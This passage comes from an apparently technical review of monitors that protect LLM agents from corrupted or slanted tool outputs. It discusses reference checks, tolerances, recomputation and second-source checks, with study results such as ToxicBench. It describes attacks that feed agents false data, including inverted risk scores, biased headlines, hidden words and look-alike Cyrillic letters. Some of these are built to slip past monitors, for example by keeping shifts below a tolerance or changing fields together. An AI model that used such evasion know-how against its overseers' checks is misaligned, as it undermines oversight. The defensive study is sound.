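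*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, which uses such rules. Its learned checks cover the presence and type of fields, positive values, permitted categories, linear relations between fields, date order and echoed arguments. An echoed argument is a part of the request that the tool repeats in its response, such as a city name. If the user asked about London and the response is labelled "Manchester", comparing the label with the request reveals the error.

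SilentGuard looks for tool responses that report success but do not answer the request, for instance because the tool ignored a filter, misread a condition or capped a total. Some of these failures break a rule that holds for every correct tool. If an agent asks for orders above $100, for example, every order in the response must be above $100. A rule learned from a few clean outputs is less certain, because the pattern may be a coincidence. SilentGuard therefore withholds values that break the first kind of rule, but only adds a warning to values that break a learned rule.

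Cross-field checks work less well when an attacker changes several fields together. Wu and colleagues ran some of their corruptions separately with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The third column of the table subtracts the repeat divergence of 0.174:

| Corruption | Decision divergence | Above repeat divergence | Steps with a stock that was too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.3% |
| Risk scores inverted | 0.224 | 0.050 | 84.3% |
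| Supporting figures rescaled | 0.240 | 0.066 | 83.9% |
| All four corruptions | 0.384 | 0.210 | 92.6% |

Suppose a monitor checks that stocks with higher risk scores have higher volatility. If only the scores are inverted, Procter & Gamble has the highest risk score and a volatility of 12%, while Tesla has the lowest score and a volatility of 55%, so the monitor would flag the output. It would also flag the output if only the volatility figures are rescaled, because Procter & Gamble keeps its score of 1 but has a higher volatility (24%) than Tesla (17%). If both changes are made, the volatilities match the false scores and the output passes.

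Wu and colleagues did not test this rule, and it would need some tolerance for mismatches even on clean data. In one clean output, Linde had a higher risk score than Verizon but lower volatility. The combined attack also included the biased headlines and TQQQ, so the extra damage in the last row does not come only from the matching figures.

### A correct amount for the wrong shop

A value can pass every check on its size and still belong to something else. Suppose an agent asks for the March sales of shop 14, and a faulty database query returns the figures of shop 41 under the label "shop 14":

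| | Shop 14, true | Shop 41, true | Returned for shop 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-store sales | $31,000 | $36,500 | $36,500 |
| Online sales | $17,200 | $15,400 | $15,400 |
| Total | $48,200 | $51,900 | $51,900 |

The output has the right fields and types. The returned total of $51,900 passes the range check if monthly totals for shops in this chain normally lie between $20,000 and $90,000. In-store and online sales add up to the total because all three figures come from the same real shop. The label matches the request, so a check on echoed arguments also passes. Limits specific to shop 14 would help only if the two shops differed a lot in size.

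A total for the whole chain may not reveal the error either. If the query swaps the two shops, their combined sales are still $100,100. Similarly, inverting the ten risk scores in the replay study moved their average only from 2.9 to 3.1, although the scores for Tesla, Verizon and Procter & Gamble were each off by 4 points. A monitor that tracked the average would probably have missed the inversion.

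A monitor can check whether the amount matches shop 14 by adding up the transactions labeled with that shop number or by looking up the shop in separate accounts. Either method gives $48,200, which is $3,700 less than the tool returned.

### Recomputing from source rows

Recomputation repeats a calculation from the underlying records. It suits agents that write database queries, because a query can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives several examples, such as queries that group records by the wrong key or omit a filter. In one case, the agent explains that it excluded trial accounts, but its query includes them. A monitor that reads only the explanation would approve the result.

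The monitor must work from its own definition of the result, because rerunning a flawed query from the agent will give the same wrong answer. That definition must also match the user's decision. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes a business report that gives total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, and a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. In both cases, repeating the arithmetic would confirm the result without catching the error.

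Recomputation is practical for standard figures, such as monthly sales, that many requests use and that already have a definition. It is much harder for open-ended analysis, because the monitor would have to interpret each new request as well as the agent does.

*Fail Loudly* (2026) gives an idea of how much automatic validation can achieve in open-ended work. It tested RADAR, a system that validates an agent's data analysis while it runs, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. RADAR gave a plausible but wrong answer without any warning in 289 tasks (27%), compared with 405 for DS-STAR, an agent that already verified its own work in repeated rounds. RADAR also left fewer tasks unanswered (24, compared with 84), so it did not reduce silent errors simply by refusing more often. Changes to how the agent explored the data also contributed to the improvement, so validation accounts for only part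 of it.

Recomputation also depends on the source rows being correct. If a till recorded the wrong amounts, or an attacker altered the transactions, adding up the rows again will give the same false total. To detect the error, the monitor needs a record from outside the affected system.

### Comparing with a reference

The reference check that Wu and colleagues tested has a simple rule. Let r be the reference score of a stock, r̂ the score that the tool returned, and τ the tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm at a step if

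|r̂ − r| > τ

for at least one stock. The comparison is strict, so a tolerance of 1 allows a deviation of exactly 1 point.

The inversion replaces r with 6 − r, which shifts the score by |6 − 2r|:

| Stocks | True score | Inverted score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, Verizon | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Linde, ExxonMobil | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| JPMorgan, Merck | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Amazon, Simon Property, 3M | 4 | 2 | 2 |
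| Tesla | 5 | 1 | 4 |

At a tolerance of 1, eight of the ten stocks can trigger the alarm. At a tolerance of 2, only Tesla, Verizon and Procter & Gamble can. A tolerance of 3 gives the same result as 2, because no score moved by exactly 3 points.

Wu and colleagues applied the rule to the saved tool outputs from all seven models. The "stocks requested" column gives the median number that the agent asked for:

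| Model | Stocks requested | Caught at tolerance 1 | Caught at tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 100% | 18.3% |

These figures show that the rule works when the reference is perfect. The tool's clean scores came from the same fixed database as the reference, so the rule could not have raised a false alarm on clean data. An operator with two separately maintained databases will find some differences that are not caused by corruption or manipulation, and has to measure the false alarm rate before relying on the check. The monitor also never interrupted an agent, so the results don't show what the agents would have done after an alarm.

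A reference check detects corruption only in the fields it covers. If an attacker had rescaled the volatility and expected return but left the risk scores alone, every score would have matched, and this monitor would have flagged nothing at any tolerance. In the separate run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescaling those two fields changed recommendations slightly more than inverting the risk scores did.

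The monitor also needs a rule for entries that are not in the reference data. TQQQ was not in the ten-stock database, so there was no true score to compare with its displayed score of 1. An alarm for any product outside an approved list would have caught TQQQ every time it appeared. Counting the entries also helps, because a missing stock has no displayed score to check.

### Where to place the check

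The detection rate for Qwen2.5-7B was low because the tool put the stocks closest to the user's risk level first and then shortened the list. It measured closeness using the corrupted scores, so the corruption affected which evidence reached the monitor.

For a cautious user, the target score is 2. After the inversion, Amazon, Simon Property and 3M each have a displayed score of 2 and rank first. JPMorgan, Merck, Tesla and TQQQ are tied for fourth, one point away from the target. A list of five therefore contains the top three and two of the four tied products. At a tolerance of 2, the monitor can raise an alarm only if Tesla is one of those two. At a tolerance of 1, Amazon's score alone is enough to raise an alarm.

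The number of stocks requested does not fully explain the results. Ministral 3 14B also asked for a median of five stocks, yet the monitor caught every corrupted step. GPT-5.2 asked for a median of ten, and the monitor missed 6.5% of its corrupted steps. A median can hide large variation between calls, so an operator should not assume that a model that usually requests long lists is safe.

When the monitor read the full list before it was sorted and cut, it caught 100% of the steps for every model, even at a tolerance of 2. A reference check should read the complete tool output, before any step that ranks, filters or shortens it. The same applies to search tools that return the top ten results and database tools that return the first page. If the provider controls the tool and passes on only the shortened list, the operator can request a longer list for the monitor than the agent needs. If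 that isn't possible, the remaining remedy is a tighter tolerance.

A drawback of early placement is that the monitor will also raise alarms about entries the agent never received. Some of these entries matter, because a false score can push a suitable stock off the list without the agent ever learning that it was available. Others have no effect on the decision. Recording whether the affected entry reached the agent helps an operator decide which alarms to handle first.

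### Small shifts and the choice of tolerance

An attacker who knows the tolerance can stay below it. Wu and colleagues tested a variant in which no risk score moved by more than 1 point. They rescaled the supporting figures by proportionally smaller amounts and left out TQQQ and the biased headlines. The variant passes a reference check with a tolerance of 1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

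| Condition | Decision divergence | Steps with a stock that was too risky | Mean excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 78.3% | 1.383 |
| Shifts of at most 1 point | 0.233 | 93.9% | 1.548 |
| Full attack | 0.384 | 92.6% | 1.652 |

The mean excess risk is the number of points by which the riskiest recommended stock exceeded the user's limit, averaged over all steps.

The preprint reports that the small shifts achieved 61% of the full attack's divergence, since 0.233 ÷ 0.384 = 0.61. This figure includes the model's random variation. Subtracting the repeat divergence of 0.174 from both values gives

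(0.233 − 0.174) ÷ (0.384 − 0.174) = 0.059 ÷ 0.210 ≈ 0.28

so the small shifts had about 28% of the full attack's effect on the recommendations. The two attacks also differ in more than the size of the shifts, because only the full attack included the headlines and TQQQ.

The small shifts were more harmful than this suggests. They raised the share of steps with an unsuitable stock by 15.6 points, slightly more than the full attack did (14.3 points). Mean excess risk rose by 0.165 points from the clean level, which is 61% of the increase under the full attack. This is probably because a one-point change can move a stock across the user's limit. If a stock with a true score of 3 is displayed as a 2, a cautious user's agent will treat it as suitable, whereas the full inversion leaves a score of 3 unchanged. Each condition covers only ten users, so the difference between the two shares (93.9%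 and 92.6%) means little, but both are well above the clean rate.

A separate experiment used the same headlines but varied the strength of the inversion. At 25% strength, scores moved by at most 1 point towards their inverted values. Divergence was 0.223, which is 0.049 above repeat divergence, and 80.9% of steps contained an unsuitable stock. At 50% strength, scores moved by up to 2 points, divergence rose to 0.299, and 96.1% of steps contained an unsuitable stock. Shifts of 1 point can therefore affect suitability differently depending on which stocks' scores change and in which direction, so an operator cannot assume that errors below the tolerance are harmless.

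The small shifts evade threshold-based monitors only when the tolerance is 1 or more, although the preprint describes them as evading all such monitors. The true risk scores in the experiment are whole numbers that never change, so the monitor could require an exact match. With a tolerance of 0, it would detect every 1-point shift in the scores it reads, without raising false alarms on clean data. An exact match would work equally well for account numbers, product codes, contract terms and final invoices, where a tolerance would let an attacker make small changes with no benefit to the operator.

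Checks need a tolerance where the true value changes over time. A stock price from one provider will differ slightly from another provider's price a few seconds later. An operator can measure these differences on clean data and set the tolerance just above their normal range. Large errors will still exceed it. The full attack changed volatility by −70% or +100% for eight of the ten stocks, so a check with even a 25% tolerance on that field would have caught it.

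The number of values matters as well, because one deviation is enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose that a clean value exceeds the tolerance once in 1,000 comparisons. If the deviations are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n comparisons is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a single output with ten stocks, this is about 1%. For a conversation of 23 steps with ten stocks each, it is about 21%, so a tolerance that seems strict for one value can interrupt about one conversation in five.

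Even a value that is usually fixed may change. If a provider changes a stock's score from 3 to 4 on Monday and the reference is not updated until Friday, an exact-match check will flag correct outputs for most of the week. Widening the tolerance to 1 would stop these alarms but also let an attacker shift any score by 1 point indefinitely. It is safer to date each reference entry and have someone confirm the change with the provider.

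## Checking text that contains no wrong numbers

News, reviews and reports can lead an agent to a bad decision even when every figure in them is correct. The checks described so far compare numbers, dates and labels, so they miss this problem. Several studies show that slanted text changes what language models conclude, but there is much less evidence on how to detect such text.

### How correct text can mislead

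Suppose an agent asks about a company whose sales grew by 2% this year and 10% last year, and which has to repay a large loan in March. A tool could return slanted text about it in four ways:

- Framing presents a fact in a favourable or unfavourable light. "Sales rise again" and "Sales growth collapses" both describe the 2%.
- Selection picks true reports that point the same way. The tool returns three analysts who recommend the stock and none of those who advise against it.
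- Omission leaves out a fact that would change the decision. The text covers the sales figures in detail but not the loan.
- Unsupported judgement adds a conclusion without evidence, such as "a sensible choice for cautious savers".

A monitor that reads only numbers cannot detect this kind of slant, however strict its tolerance. If a slanted text and a neutral text contain the same figures, the monitor receives the same input from both and flags them equally often. Omission can remove a figure, but prose has no schema listing which figures should be there, so the monitor cannot detect that one is missing.

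### The headlines-only test

Wu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of text alone. In one run of the replay study with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they left the market data clean and placed three biased headlines before the news tool's real output. One was the Tesla upgrade to "low-risk defensive". The other two falsely described Amazon and Simon Property as stable holdings, about as risky as utilities, and Procter & Gamble and Verizon as newly volatile.

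According to the preprint's abstract, biased headlines alone caused significant drift, and consistency monitors did not detect them at all. Mean decision divergence was 0.176 (p = 0.001). The quality score, which measures how well the recommendations match expert rankings, was practically unchanged at 1.005 times its clean value.

The preprint's appendices do not support the claim of significant drift:

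| Condition | Decision divergence | Steps with a stock that was too risky | Mean excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 78.3% | 1.383 |
| Clean, run again | 0.174 | – | – |
| Three biased headlines | 0.176 | 78.7% | 1.361 |
| Milder headlines that name no stock | 0.168 | 80.4% | 1.409 |

Two clean runs differed by 0.174, and the biased headlines added only 0.002 to that. The milder headlines produced less divergence than a second clean run did. The share of steps with an unsuitable stock rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about one step in 230, and mean excess risk fell slightly.

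The low p-value comes from comparing the divergence with zero. Wu and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten users' mean divergences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If all ten are positive, the sum is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 and

p = 1 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

which is the lowest value the test can give for ten users. Random variation alone makes these means positive, so the second clean run would almost certainly have given p = 0.001 as well. A proper test would subtract each user's repeat divergence from the divergence with headlines and ask whether the ten differences tend to be above zero. The appendix that subtracts repeat divergence covers only the full attack, and the preprint describes its single-corruption runs as exploratory.

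Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference in divergence between the explicit and the milder headlines (p = 0.846). They conclude that even vague, deniable wording is enough to corrupt recommendations. However, the results would also be similar if neither set of headlines had any effect. Only mean excess risk differed at the 5% level (p = 0.031), and one such result among five comparisons is weak evidence.

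Random variation also affects the preprint's claim that the corruptions overlap. The divergences for inverted scores, rescaled figures and headlines add up to 0.640, compared with 0.384 for the full attack. Subtracting repeat divergence from each value leaves 0.050 + 0.066 + 0.002 = 0.118 for the three separate corruptions and 0.210 for the full attack. The full attack therefore seems to have had a larger effect than the three corruptions added together. Biased headlines might matter more when false numbers support them, or the agreement between the false scores and the false volatility might explain the whole difference. A run with the full numerical attack and no headlines would help to separate the two explanations.

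The abstract of the later version, *Sell Me This Stock*, does not repeat the headlines-only claim. The result supports the narrower conclusion that three biased headlines had no detectable effect on this model when correct risk scores were available. The agent chose stocks mainly by filtering on those scores, so the headlines could have little influence on its choices. It saw the headlines only when it called the optional news tool. The test used one model and ten users, so it cannot rule out a small effect. It also does not cover tasks where the agent has no numerical score to rely on.

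### Evidence from trading

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways that a human reader cannot see. They did not test slanted wording, although Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that narrative framing causes losses. The study's simulated system traded ten large US stocks over 14 months, starting with $1 million. It combined a price forecast with the tone of the news, which a language model called FinBERT scored from −1 to 1. Without an attack, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% with the price forecast alone.

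In one attack, the researchers replaced Latin letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. The model then failed to link 99.1% of 6,012 headlines to the right stock. In the other attack, they added the words "losses and layoffs" to a part of the web page that browsers do not display. This reversed the tone score of 65.6% of headlines. The researchers ran a separate trial for each day on which a stock had a headline, altering only that stock's news for that day.

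The Cyrillic letters reduced the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and the hidden words reduced it by 3.18 points. The worst case for both was a loss of 17.7 points, from altered Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. The best case with Cyrillic letters was a gain of 4.58 points. These losses are only partly evidence about the effect of tone, because the letters barely changed the tone but reduced the return slightly more than the hidden words did. One altered decision changes how much money is available for later trades, so a harmless change on a single day might also have moved the final return. A control with harmless changes would show how much of the loss came from this sensitivity.

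Both attacks get past a monitor that checks only numbers, but they are easier to stop than slanted text. Software can remove text that a browser would not display and flag company names that mix two alphabets. Rizvani and colleagues assumed the trading system had no such filter.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested visible but invented news, such as the overnight arrest of a chief executive. Across 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 stocks, the invented news influenced the trading agent in 62% of cases on average, compared with 14% for "control-plane payloads", presumably text that tries to give the agent commands. The invented stories worked because they contained marks of credibility that real news also has. This is much stronger evidence than the headlines-only test that text can influence a financial agent, but the events were false, and an agent might react less to a true story with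 a slanted headline.

### Evidence on framing and spin

Research on framing began with human readers, who can reverse a preference when the same outcome is described in a different but logically equivalent way. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the wording of headlines also affects models. The researchers first rated the intensity of framing in 63,926 Chinese headlines on five levels, to learn what news outlets publish. They then gave models matched versions of headlines that differed in framing. In four independently developed model families, the framing changed how misleading and how severe the models judged a story to be. The models were judging news rather than choosing investments, so the study shows that framing affects how models evaluate text, a step that comes before making a choice.

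The slant can also come from the person asking. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from law, medicine, finance and robot simulations. It kept the facts fixed and slanted the question, added a slanted premise before a neutral question, or did both. Models that were accurate on average on each version could still change their answers between versions. The added premise is closest to a tool output, because the bias is in the text before the question and not in the question itself.

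Medical papers can report correct data and still mislead through spin, which is wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are, for example by stressing a promising trend when the main result was not significant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models rated a treatment as more beneficial when the abstract contained spin. Abstracts usually report a trial's main figures, so seeing the correct numbers does not always protect a model from spin.

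These studies and the tests of popularity claims in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* make it likely that slanted text affects some agent decisions, but they can't be used to predict how large the effect will be in a particular agent. An operator has to measure the effect on the agent's own task and compare it with how much the agent's decisions vary between repeated runs on the same input.

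### Comparing text with the numbers beside it

A monitor can look for slant in several ways. The last column of the table separates the methods that researchers have tried from proposals:

| Check | Can catch | Misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text against numbers in the same output | a speculative stock described as "defensive" | text that matches false numbers or names no subject | proposal |
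| Claims against sources | invented events and misquoted reports | true but one-sided text | proposal |
| Share of favourable reports | one-sided selection | selection that matches the tool's usual pattern | proposal |
| Tone per subject over time | a sudden change in tone | slant that was there from the start | tone scores tested for trading, not for monitoring |
| Decision without the text | text that changes the decision | whether the change was justified | used in experiments, not as a live monitor |
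| Second model as judge | loaded or overstated wording | slant that also sways the judge | tested on medical abstracts |

The first check is the easiest to add to an existing monitor. A small model or a set of rules extracts the subject, property and direction of the claim in each sentence, such as "Tesla, risk, low". A fixed word list then links the property to a data field, so that "defensive" means a risk score of 1 or 2. The monitor raises an alarm if the field contradicts the claim.

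Applied to the headlines in the replay study, these rules would give the following results:

| Claim in the text | With clean market data | With inverted risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla is defensive | score 5, alarm | score 1, passes |
| Amazon and Simon Property are stable | score 4, alarm | score 2, passes |
| Procter & Gamble and Verizon are risky | score 1, alarm | score 5, passes |
| Growth-oriented holdings are in favour | no stock named, passes | no stock named, passes |

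The check could therefore have caught the explicit headlines in the headlines-only test, where the market data was clean. The preprint's statement that these headlines evade consistency monitors is true only of monitors that ignore text. If an attacker also inverts the risk scores, the text and numbers agree and this check finds nothing, but a reference check would catch the scores, so the attacker would have to evade both checks.

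The main problem is likely to be false alarms, because changes often appear in the news before they reach the data. If a company announces heavy losses in the morning, its risk score may not change until the end of the month, so the news and the score will conflict even though both sources are working properly. The word list also needs care, since "safe" can describe a stock, a factory or a new drug.

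### Checking claims against their sources

A second approach splits the text into claims and looks for the original source of each one. For the headline "analysts upgraded Tesla to defensive", the monitor would look for the analysts' report and compare its wording with the headline. *Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends verifying where news comes from, because invented and real stories carry the same marks of credibility and a filter that reads only the content cannot tell them apart. It bases this recommendation on how the attack works and does not show how often checking the source would succeed.

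Checking claims against their sources works for invented events and misquotations, but much less well for slanted text. A slanted statement such as "Sales rise again" can be supported by the company's accounts. A judgement such as "suitable for cautious savers" may have no source, and a monitor that flagged every unsupported opinion would flag a large part of ordinary financial journalism.

To detect omissions, a monitor needs a list of what the text should contain. For a loan decision, the list might include income, existing debt and missed payments. The monitor would report any item missing from the text. This method suits routine decisions, where an expert can write the list in advance, but it won't detect the omission of an unusual fact that nobody thought to list.

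### Checking a selection of reports

Selection is invisible in any single report, so a monitor has to compare what the tool returned with what was available. Suppose there are 12 reports on a company, of which 4 are favourable, and the tool returns 3. If it chose at random, there would be 12 × 11 × 10 ÷ 6 = 220 possible sets of three, with these probabilities:

| Favourable reports among the 3 | Number of sets | Probability |
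|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 112 | 50.9% |
| 2 | 48 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8% |

The probability of drawing three favourable reports is 4/220, or 1.8%. Getting this result in two independent draws has a probability of (4/220)², or about 0.03%.

The 1.8% probability assumes that the tool chooses reports at random, but search tools rank them by relevance, date, popularity or payment. The favourable reports may simply be newer or more widely read, so the low probability is evidence against random choice but not evidence of manipulation. The 0.03% is even less reliable, because a tool that receives the same query twice will usually return the same three reports, in which case the second result adds no information.

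The tool's own record is a better baseline. An operator can collect similar queries from a period when the tool was working properly and count how often all three results were favourable. If this happened in 15% of cases, one more instance is weak evidence of a problem. A rise from 15% to 40% over several hundred queries would be worth investigating, and the methods for accumulating weak evidence in "Detecting gradual drift in tool outputs" apply here. If the tool has always been biased towards certain reports, the baseline will contain the same bias, so this comparison can only detect a change.

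In this example, the check is also much better at detecting favourable selection than unfavourable selection. If someone suppressed all 4 favourable reports, the tool would return 3 unfavourable ones, which would happen by chance 25.5% of the time. Requesting 5 reports helps somewhat, because the chance of getting no favourable one falls to 56/792, or 7.1%.

Both calculations require the full set of reports and the number that are favourable. The monitor therefore needs an index of reports that the search tool does not control, and a person or program has to classify each report. Small errors in either can change the result considerably. If 6 of the 12 reports were really favourable, the chance of drawing three favourable ones would be 20/220, or 9.1%, about five times as high.

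### Measuring tone over time

A monitor can score the tone of each text, average the scores for each company and compare that average with the company's past averages. The trading system built by Rizvani and colleagues already calculates such an average for its trades. They list nine headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024, with an average score of 0.50. Adding the hidden words lowered the average to −0.89, a drop of 1.39 on a scale 2 points wide. A daily tone monitor would probably have caught this, although genuinely bad news could cause a similar drop.

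The trading system uses a seven-day average, so the same drop appears as only 1.39 ÷ 7 = 0.20 on the first day. A monitor that reads only this average could easily miss the attack. The Cyrillic letters would hardly have affected the tone, but the number of headlines linked to Nvidia fell from eight to zero. A monitor should therefore record the number of texts as well as their tone.

Measured tone also depends on which model scores the text. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) used six leading models to extract the tone of headlines and predict stock returns. Their results differed substantially, and the researchers attribute this to systematic differences in how the models reason about causes, not to random noise. Replacing the scoring model can therefore make the tone of the news appear to change. To avoid this, the operator should rescore the old texts with the new model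 before comparing them with new ones.

### Rerunning the decision without the text

The most direct way to find out whether a text affected a decision is to rerun the decision without it. Wu and colleagues' headlines-only test is one such experiment. It also shows why one rerun is not enough for a model whose outputs vary randomly, because a single comparison would have shown a divergence of about 0.17 with or without the headlines.

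Several runs of each kind solve this problem at a cost. Suppose an operator runs the decision n times with the text and n times without it. The operator then measures whether the lists differ more between the two groups than within them, and compares this result with every other way of dividing the 2n lists into two equal groups. There are

(2n)! ÷ (2 × n! × n!)

such divisions. For n = 3 this gives 10, so the lowest possible p-value is 10%, even if the text completely changes the decision. For n = 4 it gives 35, and the lowest p-value is 2.9%. An operator who wants to test one text at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least eight runs for a single decision. This is affordable for a large loan or trade, but for routine decisions it is more practical to test a sample and average the results. A model that runs locally with randomness switched off needs only one run of each kind.

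If removing the text changes the decision, the text had influence, but it may not have been slanted. A true report of fraud, for example, should change an investment recommendation. To test for slant, the monitor could instead replace the text with a neutral version that keeps all the facts, much as *FramingQA* varies the wording while keeping the facts fixed. If the decision then changes, the wording is the likely cause. This variant is a proposal, and it works only if the rewriting model does not drop or alter any facts. It also cannot detect omissions or one-sided selection, because the neutral version contains only the facts in the original.

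### Using a second model as judge

An operator can also ask a second model whether a text is slanted. *Caught in the Web of Words* tested three methods of this kind on medical abstracts. One added a correct label to the prompt stating whether the abstract contained spin, which reduced the average difference between the ratings of abstracts with and without spin to 1.94 points on the study's scale. Another used labels that each model had produced itself, and the difference was 2.59 points, still smaller than with no label.

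The third method used a single prompt to ask the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then interpret the trial. For questions about the treatment's benefit, the study's rigour and interest in reading the full text, this reduced the difference even more than the correct labels did. The method needs no outside information, so an operator can easily try it on other kinds of text.

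Medical abstracts may be unusually easy to check, because a judge can compare the wording with the trial's results in the same text. A short headline often contains nothing to compare the wording with. Medicine also has an established concept of spin, while financial news has no clear line between a slanted report and a justified opinion.

A second model is also not fully independent of the first. Framing affected all four model families in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, so a judge from another company may share the agent's bias and approve the text. Disagreement between the judge and the agent is also hard to interpret, because Cheng and colleagues found systematic differences between models on ordinary headlines. The judge should at least see the text without the agent's reasoning, which could persuade it, and have access to data from a source other than the tool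 that supplied the text.

Operators should test any judge on real news before they use it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends reporting how often attacks succeed at a stated false alarm rate on real news. Without that rate, a judge that flags every enthusiastic headline would look like an excellent detector.

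## Checking against a second source

A fixed reference settles whether a value is right, but few operators have one for live prices, query results or search results. They have to ask again instead, by repeating the call, querying the same data in another way or going to another provider. A second check helps only if it can return different evidence from the first, and that depends on what the two have in common:

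| Second check | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same call again | a fault that affected only the first call | a fault that repeats |
| Different query to the same data | a wrong calculation, label or summary | errors in the data |
| Different provider | errors in the first provider's data | errors that both providers took from the same origin |

### The ToxicBench experiment

*When Tools Silently Lie* introduces ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that measures whether agents check a tool output and whether the check changes their answer. Each task has a question and one or more small tables. A proxy, a program between the tool and the agent, lets the tool run normally and then alters the result. In one example, the tool correctly reports that Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, and the proxy changes the name to Store A. The table stays the same, so an agent that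 rereads the rows can still find the right answer.

Some of the proxy's errors are numerical. It scales a total or an average, reverses a sign, inverts a ratio, uses the wrong denominator, omits a filter, converts units wrongly or puts the wrong name at the top of a ranking. Others change what the data means. The proxy swaps the labels of two entities or of the treatment and control groups, swaps the meanings of two columns, supplies an outdated description of the data, or returns rows and snippets that support a wrong conclusion (biased retrieval).

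The researchers ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, which are software packages that run the agent loop. Success fell by 26–39 percentage points:

| Framework | Success, clean | Success, corrupted | Runs that received an altered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% |

These drops understate the effect of a bad output, because in some runs the agent never made a call that the proxy could alter. If those runs succeeded as often as clean ones, the drop among the remaining runs was about 37 points for LangGraph, 53 for smolagents and 30 for AutoGen.

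A comparison of GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B used a smaller set of 58 tasks and the same frameworks. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and framework. The last two columns cover only runs with an altered tool output. A check is a new tool call that produced relevant evidence.

| Error | Success | Adopted with no check or stated doubt | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
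| Total or average scaled | 50% | 62% | 21% |
| Ranking swapped | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Labels swapped | 59% | 55% | 21% |
| Treatment and control swapped | 59% | 50% | 18% |
| Outdated description | 65% | 33% | 67% |
| Biased retrieval | 69% | 22% | 44% |
| Column meanings swapped | 96% | 0% | 46% |

Label swaps did almost as much damage as false totals, and agents checked a second source in only about a fifth of the runs. They checked more often when retrieval was biased, in 44% of runs, but recovered the right answer in only 35%, the widest gap for any error type. The tasks differed between error types, so the table does not strictly rank them. It omits reversed signs because the proxy sometimes changed the wrong number.

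### A second attempt after a single corruption

The researchers then compared four protocols on the 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph. The proxy altered only the first suitable output in each task.

- In a single run, the agent does the task once.
- In a plain retry, it does the task twice, without seeing its first answer the second time, and the second answer counts.
- In verification, the second run receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and has to check it against the data.
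- The guided checklist adds a list of things to check to both runs, including ranges, filters, units, denominators, labels and dates.

| Protocol | Success, clean | Success, corrupted | Corrupted, judged by people (20 tasks) | Mean time, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 99% | 89% | 80% | 16.9 s |
| Plain retry | 99% | 100% | 100% | 35.9 s |
| Verification | 92% | 90% | 100% | 33.6 s |
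| Guided checklist | 98% | 97% | 95% | 39.8 s |

The plain retry did well because the proxy, once it had altered one output, left the rest of the task alone, including the second run. The agent therefore got correct results the second time whether or not anyone had asked it to verify anything. The retry's gain of 11 points over a single run (95% interval 5.6 to 17.1) came mostly from numerical tasks, where the single run succeeded only 81% of the time. After receiving an altered number, the single-run agent looked for fresh evidence in 3% of cases, compared with 76% in tasks about labels and meanings.

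Verification looks worse than a plain retry, but scoring errors may explain much of the gap. Two people judged answers to 20 separate tasks and accepted six verification answers that the scoring program had marked wrong, four from corrupted runs and two from clean ones. The experiment is good evidence that a second attempt helps when faults are brief, but it doesn't show which kind of second attempt is best. Each kind roughly doubles the time.

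*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) found a similar benefit on 31 mathematics problems, with at most one corrupted tool call per problem. Without a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the corrupted problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. Both solved 100% when the software made them reconsider before submitting an answer. When the agents could choose whether to call a separate verifier, accuracy was only 79–85%, mainly because they rarely called it. They used a fresh copy of the model in 7 of 54 runs and a mathematical cross-check in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of those 26 runs, although the agents may have called the verifier mainly when the error was easy to spot.

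This is a good reason to make checks mandatory, but the 100% figure is too optimistic for persistent faults. In 11 of the 55 runs with mandatory reconsideration, the agent repeated the same call and got the true value. For example, the tool first returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, then 16. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without a tool.

### When the second check is corrupted too

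ToxicBench tested recurring faults by having the proxy alter each suitable output with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. It ran 131 tasks, including 13 that joined several tables, with each of the three two-run protocols at each probability, for 1,572 runs.

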